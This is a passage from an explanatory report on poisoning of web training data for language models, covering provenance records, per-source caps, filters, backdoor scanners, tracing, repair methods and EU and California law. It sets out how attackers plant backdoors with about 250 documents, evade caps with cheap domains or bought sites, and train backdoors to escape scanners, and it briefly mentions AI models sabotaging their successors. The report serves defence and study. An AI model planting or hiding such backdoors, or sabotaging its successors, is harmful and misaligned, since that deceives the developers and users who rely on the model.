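The system depends on trust in Wikimedia, which could alter the history. Its administrators can also hide old versions from the public. An account name doesn't identify a person, and one person can run several accounts. The history also doesn't show that an article's sources are reliable. DFRLab counted 1,907 links to the Pravda network, all on pages with public histories. Most corpora keep only an article's text, so a maintainer who wants developers to be able to use the history has to record the version number too.

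### Records for whole datasets

A corpus often combines data with different origins. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) reports an audit of 44 popular collections of fine-tuning data, which contained 1,858 datasets. With guidance from legal and AI experts, annotators traced the data from its original sources, such as scraped websites, human writers or other models, through curated datasets to the finished collections. They also recorded licences and conditions of use.

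The audit shows that a developer who downloads one collection may be relying on dozens of earlier maintainers. But people can't trace a web corpus this way, because a single Common Crawl release covers some 40 million hosts. Maintainers of web corpora need records that software can create and read.

In *Croissant*, Akhtar, Benjelloun and colleagues (2024) introduced a standard format of the same name for describing datasets. A Croissant file lists a dataset's files and explains their structure and meaning in a form that search engines and training software can use. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) notes that the format leaves the data unchanged, so a maintainer can add a description to an existing corpus.

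Croissant has been adopted much more widely than content credentials, at least among researchers. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, requires a Croissant file with every submission to its dataset tracks, according to *Croissant Baker* (2026). That paper presents a program that writes the Croissant description from the dataset's files. On datasets held back for testing, its output agreed with existing descriptions or standards 97–100% of the time. This is good evidence that software can document a dataset's structure, but weaker evidence that it can document provenance, because files often contain no information about where their contents came from. A dishonest maintainer can also write a validly formatted description that gives a false origin.

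Software developers use a stronger kind of record, the signed build record. Encypher's program for text credentials has one on PyPI, the main public store for Python software. The record contains the hash of the finished package, the exact version of the source code, the automated process that built it, and an entry number in a public log called Sigstore. With this record, users can confirm that the process built the package from that code, though the code itself could still be malicious.

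A maintainer could create the same kind of record for each step in building a corpus. If the record for a filtering step included the program's version and settings, an outsider with the same inputs could rerun the step and check whether anyone had added pages. This works only if the program always produces the same output from the same inputs.

A simpler record is a bill of materials, which lists the components of a program or, for a corpus, would list every snapshot and dataset used, with version numbers. After researchers found a Nepenthes tarpit page in FineWeb, for example, such lists would have let developers look up which other corpora had drawn on FineWeb. Developers now have to piece that together from technical reports, many of which disclose very little.

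### Authentic does not mean harmless

A signature shows who vouched for a page, but the signer may be a poisoner. An attacker with a website can get a certificate, sign 250 poisoned documents and pass every check described so far.

The designers of provenance systems accept that a record of origin does not show whether content is true. C2PA's guiding principles state that its specifications should not judge whether provenance data is "good" or "bad". IPTC keeps a list of verified news publishers, but it confirms only that they publish news, not that the news is true or well made. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), concludes that trust in signed content depends on how far people trust the signer.

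For example, nobody disputes that RT, a well-known organisation with a long publishing record, published the article about American laboratories in Ukraine that Meta's model had memorised. A valid RT signature would have made the article's origin more certain, but its central claim would still have been false.

### Does it help to know the source?

The best argument for recording identity is that it lets maintainers see which pages share a source. They need to know this to cap the number of documents they accept from any one source, raise that cap for sources with a good track record, and remove or review everything from a source that has supplied poisoned documents.

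A cap on each source has to be a fixed number of documents. If a backdoor needs about 250 documents regardless of corpus size, limiting each source to a small percentage is almost useless. In a corpus of 9.7 billion documents, a cap of 0.01% would still allow 970,000 from one source.

Suppose an attacker needs *n* documents in the corpus, the maintainer accepts at most *k* from each source, and each new identity costs *c*. The attacker then has to spend at least

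cost = *c* × *n*/*k*

with *n*/*k* rounded up to a whole number. The table uses *n* = 250. It assumes that a domain name costs $10 and a publisher's certificate costs $500, which is within IPTC's range.

| Documents allowed per source | Sources needed | Cost with domain names | Cost with publisher certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | $30 | $1,500 |
| 10 | 25 | $250 | $12,500 |
| 1 | 250 | $2,500 | $125,000 |

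Caps based on domain names would therefore barely hinder an attacker with the $1,000 budget that Carlini and colleagues assumed, unless the caps were extremely strict. Caps based on verified publishers would cost the attacker much more, and each certificate application would risk exposing a fake company. But hardly any honest publishers have these certificates yet.

Strict caps also remove a lot of good data. A cap of ten pages per host would keep at most 402 million pages from the 40.2 million hosts in Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl, less than a fifth of the number in October's crawl. It would limit Wikipedia to ten articles per language edition. A host is also the wrong unit, because the owner of one domain can create any number of hosts under it for free. If the maintainer counts by domain instead, a million writers on one blogging service may have to share a single quota.

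Maintainers could avoid the worst of this by accepting a larger share of documents from established sources. They might take everything from a site with a ten-year record and one document in ten from a new site, so an attacker using new sites would have to publish about 2,500 documents to get 250 accepted. But a clean record may mean only that nobody has caught the site. An attacker can also publish useful pages for a year before adding any poison.

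An attacker may find it quicker to buy a site with a good record than to build one. The expired domains in Carlini and colleagues' study came with addresses that maintainers had already accepted, and some cost very little. A maintainer could stop the simplest version of this attack by resetting a site's standing whenever its domain lapsed and someone else registered it. Such resets would not reveal the sale of a company that kept the same registration, or an intruder who posted pages on someone else's site.

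If a thief copies a private key, the certificate authority can revoke the certificate, meaning it declares the certificate no longer valid, but C2PA makes checking for revocation optional. Golaszewski and colleagues describe a case in which the photographer Adam Horshack used a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one validator still reported the signature as valid and another reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation.

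C2PA left the revocation check optional to protect privacy, because the only method it permits is to ask an online service about a particular certificate. It forbids using a downloadable list of all revoked certificates, which Golaszewski and colleagues consider better for privacy. With such a list, maintainers could also check millions of files without making millions of online requests.

The team also found that someone can replace the timestamp on a signed file without detection. A maintainer who learns of a theft needs reliable timestamps to separate the files signed before it from those signed after. IPTC says that recent versions of the standard have fixed early problems, partly by requiring secure timestamps. Golaszewski and colleagues disagree, saying that the January 2026 version adopted some of their suggestions but that the April version addressed none of their remaining concerns.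 The Nikon case supports them on revocation, since C2PA-certified validators returned wrong or incomplete results.

Tracing works better against stolen keys than caps or weights do. A stolen key links all the files that the thief signed with it, so finding one poisoned file can lead to the rest. Tracing is less useful against cheap identities, and caps make it even less useful. If each domain contributes at most ten documents, finding one poisoned page leads directly to no more than nine others.

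### What would a preference for known sources exclude?

Records of origin most obviously harm people with good reason to hide their names. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, a Techdirt essay (Masnick, 2026), repeats a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A film-maker gives her name, email address and country when she installs editing software that supports C2PA. She later captures evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to pass it anonymously to investigative journalists, but the C2PA credential could identify her. The World Privacy Forum also warns that real systems may override the privacy protections in C2PA's guidance.

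IPTC suggests that a news organisation verify such a source privately, strip the original credentials from the material and sign it in the organisation's own name. That protects the source if the organisation is careful, and gives a maintainer a known publisher to judge. It doesn't help an anonymous blogger with no news organisation to vouch for them.

Small publishers would lose out because of the cost. A certificate costs a few hundred dollars a year, which is trivial for a national newspaper but a lot for a village history society. IPTC expects most of the total cost to come from fitting signatures into a publisher's existing systems.

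Common Crawl has pages going back to 2008, and nearly all of them lack a signature from the publisher. Publishers who have died or closed down can never add one. Under C2PA's guidance, someone else can add a trusted timestamp to an existing file as "proof of existence", but that would not show who wrote an archived page.

The remaining data would also be less varied. A maintainer who accepted only signed pictures would keep about one in 185 from IPTC's November sample. Even preferring pictures with ordinary photo metadata would skew the training data heavily towards some countries. Publishers in Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands scored highest on IPTC's measure of basic details such as creator and caption. In 63 of the 121 countries scored, no sampled picture had any of these details.

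A milder rule would accept unsigned pages but cap them more tightly or inspect them more closely. That would preserve most of the variety, but an attacker could leave the poison unsigned and avoid having to get a certificate. The protection would depend on how well the maintainer capped and inspected unsigned pages, which currently make up almost the entire web.

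## How can poison be found and traced if it was there from the start?

Hashes and signatures can't expose poison that was on a page from the start, so a developer can find it only by examining the text or the model trained on it. Anthropic considers poisoning somewhat favourable to defenders, because attackers must write their documents before they know how defenders will inspect the data or the model. That advantage depends on effective inspection, and most existing methods work only on a narrow range of attacks.

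### Filters for suspicious text

The most obvious filter uses a small language model to measure each document's perplexity, or how unpredictable its text is, and the maintainer discards the documents with the highest scores. This should catch much of the poison in the 250-document experiment, which consisted largely of random tokens, but it can fail when the poison is fluent. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a test on poisoned examples from three datasets. In all three, the poisoned text had lower perplexity than the clean text, with medians of 59 and 233 among the tweets. A filter set to flag under 5% of clean examples caught 2.8% of the poison in one dataset and none in the other two, so flagging 5% of examples at random would have caught more.

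Discarding the most predictable text would have worked much better on two of these datasets. But a maintainer doesn't know in advance whether the poison will be more or less predictable than the clean text, and discarding the most predictable text on the web would also remove a lot of plain, competent prose.

Removing near copies stops an attacker from poisoning a corpus by publishing one document 250 times. It did nothing against the planted comments that Graf and colleagues simulated, probably because each comment was a few dozen words on a different page of somebody else's text. The Olmo 3 team also removed repeated passages, which might catch comments that share wording.

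A maintainer can also search for phrases that have an unusually strong link to some behaviour. One simple measure is

link = *P*(behaviour | phrase) ÷ *P*(behaviour)

If one document in 10,000 turns into gibberish, but all 250 documents containing a certain phrase do, the link between the phrase and gibberish is 10,000, the ratio of the two rates. But the maintainer has to decide which behaviours to count, and a corpus of billions of documents contains many rare phrases with strong but harmless links. For example, a part number may appear only in one shop's catalogue. The search is weakest against triggers made of ordinary text, because harmless documents contain the same words. The more effective of the two triggers that Hu and colleagues tested was of this kind.

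*Phantom Transfer* tested 11 data-level defences against its attack, using fine-tuning datasets in which most or all examples were poisoned. None reliably stopped the attack, although audits of the trained model sometimes detected it.

### One find in 4,400 flags

Even a good filter has trouble with something as rare as poison. Suppose a corpus of one billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and a filter catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the clean ones:

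true finds = 250 × 0.9 = 225

false alarms = 999,999,750 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000,000

Only about one flagged document in 4,400 is poisoned. One person reading every flagged document at a minute each would need about eight working years, and might still not recognise the poison. For half the flags to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag no more than about one clean document in 4.4 million.

This matters less if the maintainer only wants a cleaner corpus, because they can discard all the flagged documents unread and lose 0.1% of the data. The 25 remaining poisoned documents would be too few for the gibberish backdoor. But an attacker can make up for the filter by planting ten times as many documents, which is why Hu and colleagues say that filters need to catch almost everything. A filter for odd text could also remove most of the corpus's text in some dialect or technical notation.

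An investigator who wants to know the trigger, or who planted it, has to examine the flagged documents rather than just discard them. Provenance can greatly reduce the number of documents to search. Graf and colleagues suggest treating pages with open comment forms as riskier, and comparing snapshots to find comments that appeared between two crawls. If 3.4% of the billion documents had comments, as in their sample, and all the poison was in those comments, the filter would have to search only 34 million documents. It would raise 34,000 false alarms, so about one flag in 150 would be correct. If only a tenth of those pages had gained comments since a snapshot known to be clean, about one flag in 16 would be correct.

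Grouping the flags by source can help even more. Suppose the billion documents come from 100 million sites with ten documents each, and the attacker used 25 of those sites. The filter will flag three or more documents on nearly all 25. If false alarms occur independently, the chance that the filter flags at least three of an honest site's ten documents is about 1.2 in 10 million, so only about 12 honest sites will reach that count. An investigator would have about 37 sites to examine, and two thirds of them would be the attacker's.

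Real results would be worse, because false alarms are not independent. A filter that wrongly flags one page of a chemistry database will probably flag them all. The method also doesn't help when each poisoned page is on a different site, as could happen with planted comments. Graf and colleagues propose removing comments or filtering them separately during text extraction. Removing them requires no detection, but it would also discard a lot of useful discussion.

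### Scanning the model for a backdoor

After training, a developer has one model to inspect instead of a billion documents, but there are too many possible triggers to try them all. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about a billion triggers of two tokens and more than 10²² of five. A scanner therefore needs a way to narrow the search.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found such clues in what a model memorises. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour it causes. It first prompts the model with only the marker that opens a user's turn and has it continue in 510 different ways. Backdoored models often reproduce the examples that poisoned them, including the trigger. The scanner then collects the fragments that recur most often and tests each as a possible trigger.

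The test uses three signs. A backdoored model tends to process the trigger separately from the rest of the prompt, its answers become less varied, and they differ from its usual answers. The scanner combines these in a weighted score,

*L* = *γA* + *δE* + *ζD*

where *A* measures how much the model connects the prompt to the candidate trigger, *E* is mainly the uncertainty in its next words, and *D* is how likely its usual answer remains. The weights are *γ*, *δ* and *ζ*, and a low score is suspicious. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and checks whether any of them substantially changes what the model writes.

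The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. In 41, the trigger made the model repeat a fixed hostile sentence, and the scanner detected 36 of these. In the other six, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner found a working trigger for five. It often succeeded with only part of the trigger, because many models also responded to incomplete versions. When it failed, the trigger was either missing from the recurring fragments or ranked below the top ten.

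The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That is encouraging, but with so few models tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The rare-event problem applies to models too. If one model in 1,000 in a public repository had a backdoor and the false-alarm rate were 5%, only about one flagged model in 58 would be poisoned.

A larger doubt is whether the scanner would work on web poisoning. The team planted their backdoors by fine-tuning, where poison can be a large part of a small dataset. A few hundred documents among billions may leave the model much less to recite. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that only one of 512 random outputs from a model with a Harry Potter backdoor was related to it. This suggests that some backdoors rarely show up on their own, but the procedure was simpler than the Microsoft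 scanner's, so the result doesn't show that the scanner would have failed.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, gave the investigator one more piece of information, the kind of misbehaviour to look for. They built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The most successful method, also the crudest, inserted about 24,000 candidate tokens into some 150 prompts, one at a time, and ranked them by how often they caused the misbehaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. But the researchers had put the trigger in the list of candidates, which a real investigator can't do, and the method is practical only for very short triggers.

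Many tokens other than the trigger also caused misbehaviour. In one model that classified requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of random candidates changed the verdict, so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. Measuring how the model's parameters respond to each candidate removed most of these false leads. Three methods that built their own candidates step by step never found the trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around a model's safety training without any backdoor.

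The same team found that scores on a truthfulness test shifted by up to 10%, while average scores on general tests hardly changed. However, they measured the shift against a clean model trained in the same way, which an investigator seldom has.

A third approach examines a model's weights without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of the trigger from each of the 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models. Attackers who know how a scanner works can often train a backdoor to evade it, and Khilar's method failed to recover the trigger from any of 16 models trained this way.

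A developer can also watch for a backdoor while the model is running. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises work with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. On known test models, probes separated the moments before misbehaviour from ordinary activity almost perfectly, without any information about the trigger. It is less certain that they work on unfamiliar backdoors. The developers of Gaperon-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining, in which nine tokens of Latin make the model switch from English to French. According to *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), probes for language still classified the text as English through the middle and later stages of processing. A monitor checking for early signs of French would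 have missed the switch.

Gaperon is a useful test because its backdoor came from pretraining, as a web attacker's would. More models like it would help show whether scanners developed on backdoors added by fine-tuning also work on those that poisoned public corpora could introduce.

### Tracing an output to its documents

Once somebody has seen a model misbehave, the next task is to find the documents responsible. The most direct method is to remove some documents, retrain the model and see whether the misbehaviour stops, but repeating this for every suspect would cost far too much. An influence function estimates the result without retraining. For a suspicious output *y* and a training document *z*, a standard form is

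score(*z*) = ∇*L*(*y*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Here *L* is the model's error and ∇*L* is its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the error fastest. *H* describes how the error curves around the trained model. A document scores highly if learning from it would push the parameters in much the same direction as learning to produce *y*.

*H* has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a model with 13 billion parameters it would contain about 1.7 × 10²⁰ numbers. Researchers use approximations, but these still require a gradient for each document. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as intractable for a corpus of trillions of tokens.

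Simplified versions often perform poorly on backdoors, even in small datasets. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) reports a test in which about a tenth of the examples were poisoned. When the researchers compared gradients for the model's whole response, about 15% of the top-ranked examples were poisoned, only slightly better than chance. When they used gradients for the margin by which the model preferred its answer, about a third were. An investigator therefore has to specify the misbehaviour precisely before looking for its cause.

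*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) reports a much better result for a method that uses the model's internal representations of each example. Starting from prompts that set off the backdoor, the method identified the 250 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 with nearly perfect accuracy. Finding 250 among several billion is far harder, and a false-alarm rate too low to notice in a set of 5,000 could flag far more clean examples than poisoned ones at that scale.

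Different attribution methods can also trace a model's behavior to different documents. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. In a dispute over who poisoned a model, investigators should report the results of several methods, including any that found nothing.

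OLMoTrace looks for matching text instead of using gradients. Its developers first index the corpus by sorting every position in it alphabetically by the text that follows. For each point in the model's answer, the program can then quickly find the longest run of words starting there that also occurs in the training data. It keeps the longest and most unusual matches and displays the documents that contain them. For one Olmo model, it searches 3.2 billion documents in about 4.5 seconds per answer, using an ordinary server with 40 terabytes of fast storage.

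Liu and colleagues point out that a match doesn't prove that the document caused the answer. The method also depends on exact wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that it often failed to trace longer passages of code to their source after the variables were renamed.

Searching for a backdoor's trigger would make more sense than searching for its output. The gibberish that followed SUDO was random, so no training document would contain a long stretch of it. But if a scanner or an alert user discovered the trigger, the same kind of index could within seconds list every document that contains it. If the trigger were rare, most of those documents would be poison, and the rare-event problem would largely disappear. An ordinary phrase would produce a much longer list, which investigators could narrow by source and date. All this requires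 the full training data, which outsiders have only for fully open models.

### Proving which data a model used

Tracing is reliable only if the developer searches the data the model was actually trained on. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the term "Proof-of-Training-Data" for any procedure that convinces a verifier which data produced a given model. In a typical scheme, the developer saves the training code, the exact order of the data and periodic copies of the model, called checkpoints, and commits to them with hashes. The verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training from the earlier one and compares the result with the later one.

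Checking every interval amounts to repeating the whole training run, as *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) notes, so a verifier would normally sample. If a developer used undeclared data in a share *q* of the intervals and the verifier checks *m* of them at random, the chance of catching it is roughly

1 − (1 − *q*)ᵐ

If undeclared data affected 1% of the training intervals, 100 checks would have a 63% chance of catching at least one of them. If it affected only one interval in 10,000, the chance would be 1%. Sampling is therefore better at exposing a secret dataset than at exposing a few hundred extra documents. Choi and colleagues add a check that needs no retraining. A model temporarily does better on data it has just learned from, so testing a checkpoint on a particular document can show whether that document was in the latest batch.

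These schemes require the verifier to see the data. A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer prove the same thing while keeping the data secret, but it would take far more computation. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) cites overheads of 518 to 4,200 times the training time for logistic regression, one of the simplest models in use. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later system took about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a modest image model. At that speed, a run of 100,000 steps would take nearly three years to prove.

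Liang and colleagues avoid the heavy computation by proving how well a finished model performs. The developer commits to the model, an auditor then chooses test questions, and the developer proves how well the model does on them. The main calculations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. Such a proof would stop a developer from swapping in a different model for the audit, but it doesn't establish what data the model learned from. If the auditor's questions don't include the trigger, a backdoored model will pass.

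*PAL\*M* (2026) describes a system that trains a model inside secure hardware, an isolated part of a processor. The hardware hashes the training data and the finished model, then signs the hashes. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage* warns that an attacker could still replace the model after the hardware has hashed it, and proposes a way to detect the replacement.

All these methods check whether the model came from the stated corpus. They would expose an intruder who changed the files between the maintainer's check and the training run, but not poison already in the stated corpus. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) also explicitly excludes attacks in which the developer forges the dataset. But a proof could be useful after someone discovers a poisoned page. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system in which a developer commits to a dataset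 and a model, and auditors can later request calculations on either. An auditor could, for example, request a check of whether the dataset contains that page.

### Lot numbers for models

If poison was in a corpus from the start, everyone who used the same snapshot received it, and a good record would identify them. A drug company can recall a bad batch by lot number in the same way. Lot numbers were little help in the Tylenol recall because the poisoning happened after the bottles left the factory.

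The record would have to link each page's hash to the snapshots that contain it, each snapshot to the corpora built from it, and each corpus to the models trained on it. It should also include models that others fine-tuned from these, since they may have inherited the backdoor. The bill of materials already described would cover the corpora. For the models, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) lists what a developer would need to save, including the sequence of training batches and regular checkpoints.

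The order of the training data shows when the poison first entered training. If that was late in training, the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint and repeat only the last part. If the poisoned documents were scattered at random through pretraining, there is probably no useful clean checkpoint. With 250 such documents, the first would appear on average after 0.4% of the run.

A developer can easily withdraw a model that runs on their own servers. Nobody can recall an open model from the people who have downloaded it, so the developer can only publish a warning and a replacement. Deleting a poisoned document from the corpus doesn't change a model already trained on it, and the document's influence can't be separated from the rest of the model.

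### Retraining, further training and unlearning

The most thorough repair is to remove the poison and retrain the model from scratch. A smaller training run gives a rough estimate of the cost. Graf and colleagues trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on about 52 billion tokens in roughly nine hours, using four servers with Nvidia H100 chips. The computing needed grows roughly in proportion to both parameters and tokens, so training a model with 13 billion parameters on Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion tokens would take about 1,140 times as much, or 41,000 server-hours. At an assumed $20 an hour, that would cost about $800,000, not counting staff, failed runs or post-training. The largest commercial models cost far more.

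Even retraining fails if enough poison stays in the corpus, because the remaining documents can plant the backdoor again. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, stress that investigators may have identified only some of the poisoned documents after an attack, whereas in privacy cases a developer knows exactly which records to delete. Investigators may not have to find every poisoned document, but they can't easily tell how many remain.

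Further training on clean data is much cheaper. Using 1% as many tokens would cost about 1% as much, or $8,000 in the example. The results are unpredictable, though. Further training greatly reduced the brand preferences that Graf and colleagues had planted in their larger models, but did not weaken the ordinary-trigger backdoor in the agents that Hu and colleagues trained.

Training aimed at the backdoor works better than ordinary safety training. In targeted latent adversarial training, for example, the developer disturbs the model's internal activity to provoke a certain kind of misbehaviour and trains the model to behave well anyway. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that this improved backdoor removal in test models without knowledge of the trigger. But Hubinger and colleagues found that another kind of adversarial training made backdoors harder to detect, as Bullwinkel and colleagues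 recount. If the repaired model shows no misbehaviour in tests, the developer may have removed the backdoor or only hidden it.

Unlearning is meant to cancel the effect of particular documents without retraining. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that leading unlearning methods failed to remove data poisoning. Newer methods have reported better results. *DUP* (2025) describes a method that identifies suspicious examples and then trains the model to forget them. It reports removing backdoors from language models with little loss of normal performance. Schoepf and Foster, working with only part of the poison identified, reduced the average loss of accuracy to 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for an earlier method. But *MUBox* (2025), a comparison of methods on image models, found that success varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack, even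 when the developer had identified the poisoned data.

A cruder option is to delete parts of the model in the hope that the backdoor is concentrated there. When Hughes and colleagues removed half the attention heads, which are among a model's main components, the success rate of backdoors that disabled refusals fell from about 21% to 10%. The models kept only about three quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. Backdoors that changed the tone of answers were harder to remove, and some became stronger when more of the model was deleted.

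| Repair | Cost | What the developer must know | Effect on a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The full cost of training | Most or all of the poisoned documents | Removes it, unless enough poison remains |
| Further clean training | A small fraction of training | Nothing about the attack | Ranges from almost none to a large reduction |
| Training against a behaviour | A small fraction of training | The kind of misbehaviour | Better than ordinary safety training in tests |
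| Unlearning | A small fraction of training, and some accuracy | At least some poisoned examples | Varies with the attack and the method |
| Deleting parts of the model | Very little computing, but a large loss of ability | Nothing about the attack | Partial, and sometimes makes it worse |

The developer could sensibly withdraw the model first, try a repair that takes less compute than retraining, and test the result with the known trigger and variations on it. The repaired model could then go back into use while the developer decides whether the harm justifies retraining. This repair may be enough for a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish, but even a small remaining chance of failure could be unacceptable if the backdoor runs an attacker's commands.

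Developers can also limit the damage from backdoors they have not found. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to control what an agent does than to guarantee clean data, for example by running it in an isolated environment and requiring a person to approve risky commands. These controls work whatever the trigger is, because the agent has to issue the command before it can do harm. They don't protect against a model that has learned to slant its answers, because those answers do harm without any command.

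## What do laws and official guidance require?

Developers who offer AI in the European Union or California must disclose, in general terms, where their training data came from. Far fewer are legally required to protect that data from tampering, and the most specific official advice on hashes and signatures is not legally binding.

### Duties to disclose sources

The EU's AI Act requires every developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, including an open model, to publish a summary of its training content. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older ones have until 2 August 2027. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers must fill in a fixed template that lists their crawlers, the period of collection, the large public datasets they used and the top 10% of the web domains they scraped. Small and medium-sized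 companies can list 5% of the domains or 1,000, whichever is fewer. Since August 2026, a developer that publishes no summary has risked a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The summary could help an investigator who has found poisoned data in a well-known public dataset identify which models were trained on it. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model must also refer to the original model's summary, so the investigator could trace a backdoor from one model to the next.

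The summary is much less useful for tracing a single page. If an attacker spread 250 documents over 25 small sites, those sites would probably not be on the list of top domains. Even if one were, the summary would not give the page's version or hash. The Commission designed the template mainly to help copyright holders and others exercise their legal rights, and it requires less detail about some kinds of source to protect trade secrets.

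California's law applies to more companies but requires less. Since 1 January 2026, Civil Code section 3111 (AB 2013) has required developers of generative AI systems to post a high-level summary of their training data. It applies to developers of any size and covers systems released since 2022 that Californians can use, including free ones. The summary must address 12 topics, including the datasets' sources or owners, when the developer collected the data and first used it, and whether the developer cleaned or modified it. None of the 12 concerns protection against tampering. The law uses the phrase "security and integrity" only to exempt AI systems that have this as their sole purpose.

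The disclosures developers have published so far would hardly help anyone looking for poisoned data. OpenAI and xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, name only broad groups of sources, such as public internet data, as Popular AI reports in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). The California law sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its general unfair competition law.

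xAI is trying to overturn the law. It argues that California is forcing it to speak, that the law is too vague, and that even a partial list of sources could show rivals which data to collect. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, partly because xAI relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). An appeals court heard xAI's challenge to that refusal on 18 November and had not ruled ten days later. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, filed a brief arguing that the public needs more information about how companies build these systems, as the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) explains.

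The case matters for tamper evidence because a useful provenance record would be far more detailed than the summary xAI objects to. California has defended its law partly by arguing that it requires only high-level descriptions. The state could not use that defence for a rule requiring a list of pages. A rule requiring developers to publish only the root of a Merkle tree might be easier to defend, since the root reveals almost nothing about the contents.

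### Duties to secure data

The AI Act mentions data poisoning by name. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk AI systems must include measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate their training data. High-risk systems include those for hiring, education, law enforcement and credit, and some safety components of regulated products. Having millions of users does not by itself make a general-purpose chatbot high-risk.

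These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union postponed them in an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus because the technical standards that companies needed to show compliance were not ready (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*).

| High-risk system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| New stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring or law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
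| New systems in regulated products, such as medical devices and toys | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use by then | Only after a significant change in design |
| Existing systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The FDA gave shops until February 1984 to clear unsealed medicines from their shelves. The exception for existing AI systems is more generous, because a company can keep selling an unchanged high-risk system indefinitely unless it is meant for public authorities.

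The amendment also lets the Commission limit the Article 15 duties for some products whose own safety rules give equal or better protection. The Commission must decide which products by August 2027. Industrial machinery has already moved to a separate regime, under which the Commission must add comparable AI requirements to the machinery rules.

Even when Article 15 applies, it doesn't specify hashes, signatures or any other method, and a company could argue that checking billions of web pages is not "appropriate" to the risks of its product. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in both this article and the separate one for the most powerful general-purpose models.

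A related provision, the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires developers of high-risk systems to have suitable practices for managing training data, including its collection and origin. The data must also be, as far as possible, free of errors. That wouldn't necessarily exclude poisoned documents, because a document can plant a backdoor without containing any false statements. These duties start on the same dates as those in Article 15.

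Many companies will build high-risk systems on another developer's general-purpose model without seeing the web data it was trained on. The AI Act requires suppliers to agree in writing to provide the information and technical access these companies need to comply. The maker of a hiring tool, for example, might be able to use this agreement to ask about poisoning. But the rule exempts free, open-source tools and components unless they are general-purpose models, so the company probably can't use it to demand much from the maintainer of a free public corpus. It is also unclear whether a corpus counts as a component.

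The act has a separate security rule for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". A model is presumed to pose this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the models and the equipment they run on. An explanatory, non-binding passage in the act's introduction mentions securing datasets as one way to do this.

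A voluntary code of practice adds some detail. Its security appendix, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, commits signatories to "checking training data for indications of tampering". The commitment is listed among protections against insiders, including AI models that might sabotage their successors. A developer could reasonably read it as covering altered files on its own servers but not a poisoned page that a stranger published. The code also doesn't require developers to store data in a way that makes tampering detectable.

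In the United States, the two best-known state laws on advanced AI barely address the integrity of training data. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must explain how they protect the weights (parameters) of unreleased models from theft or unauthorised changes, but it doesn't have to cover training data. A developer that included data checks in its plan would have to carry them out.

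SB 53 also requires reports of critical safety incidents, including unauthorised changes to a model's weights that lead to death or injury. Web poisoning probably wouldn't qualify even if it caused such harm, because the developer changes the weights itself when it trains on the poisoned page. A developer that found a backdoor before it hurt anyone would normally not have to report it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar and doesn't appear to go further on training data.

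### Official guidance

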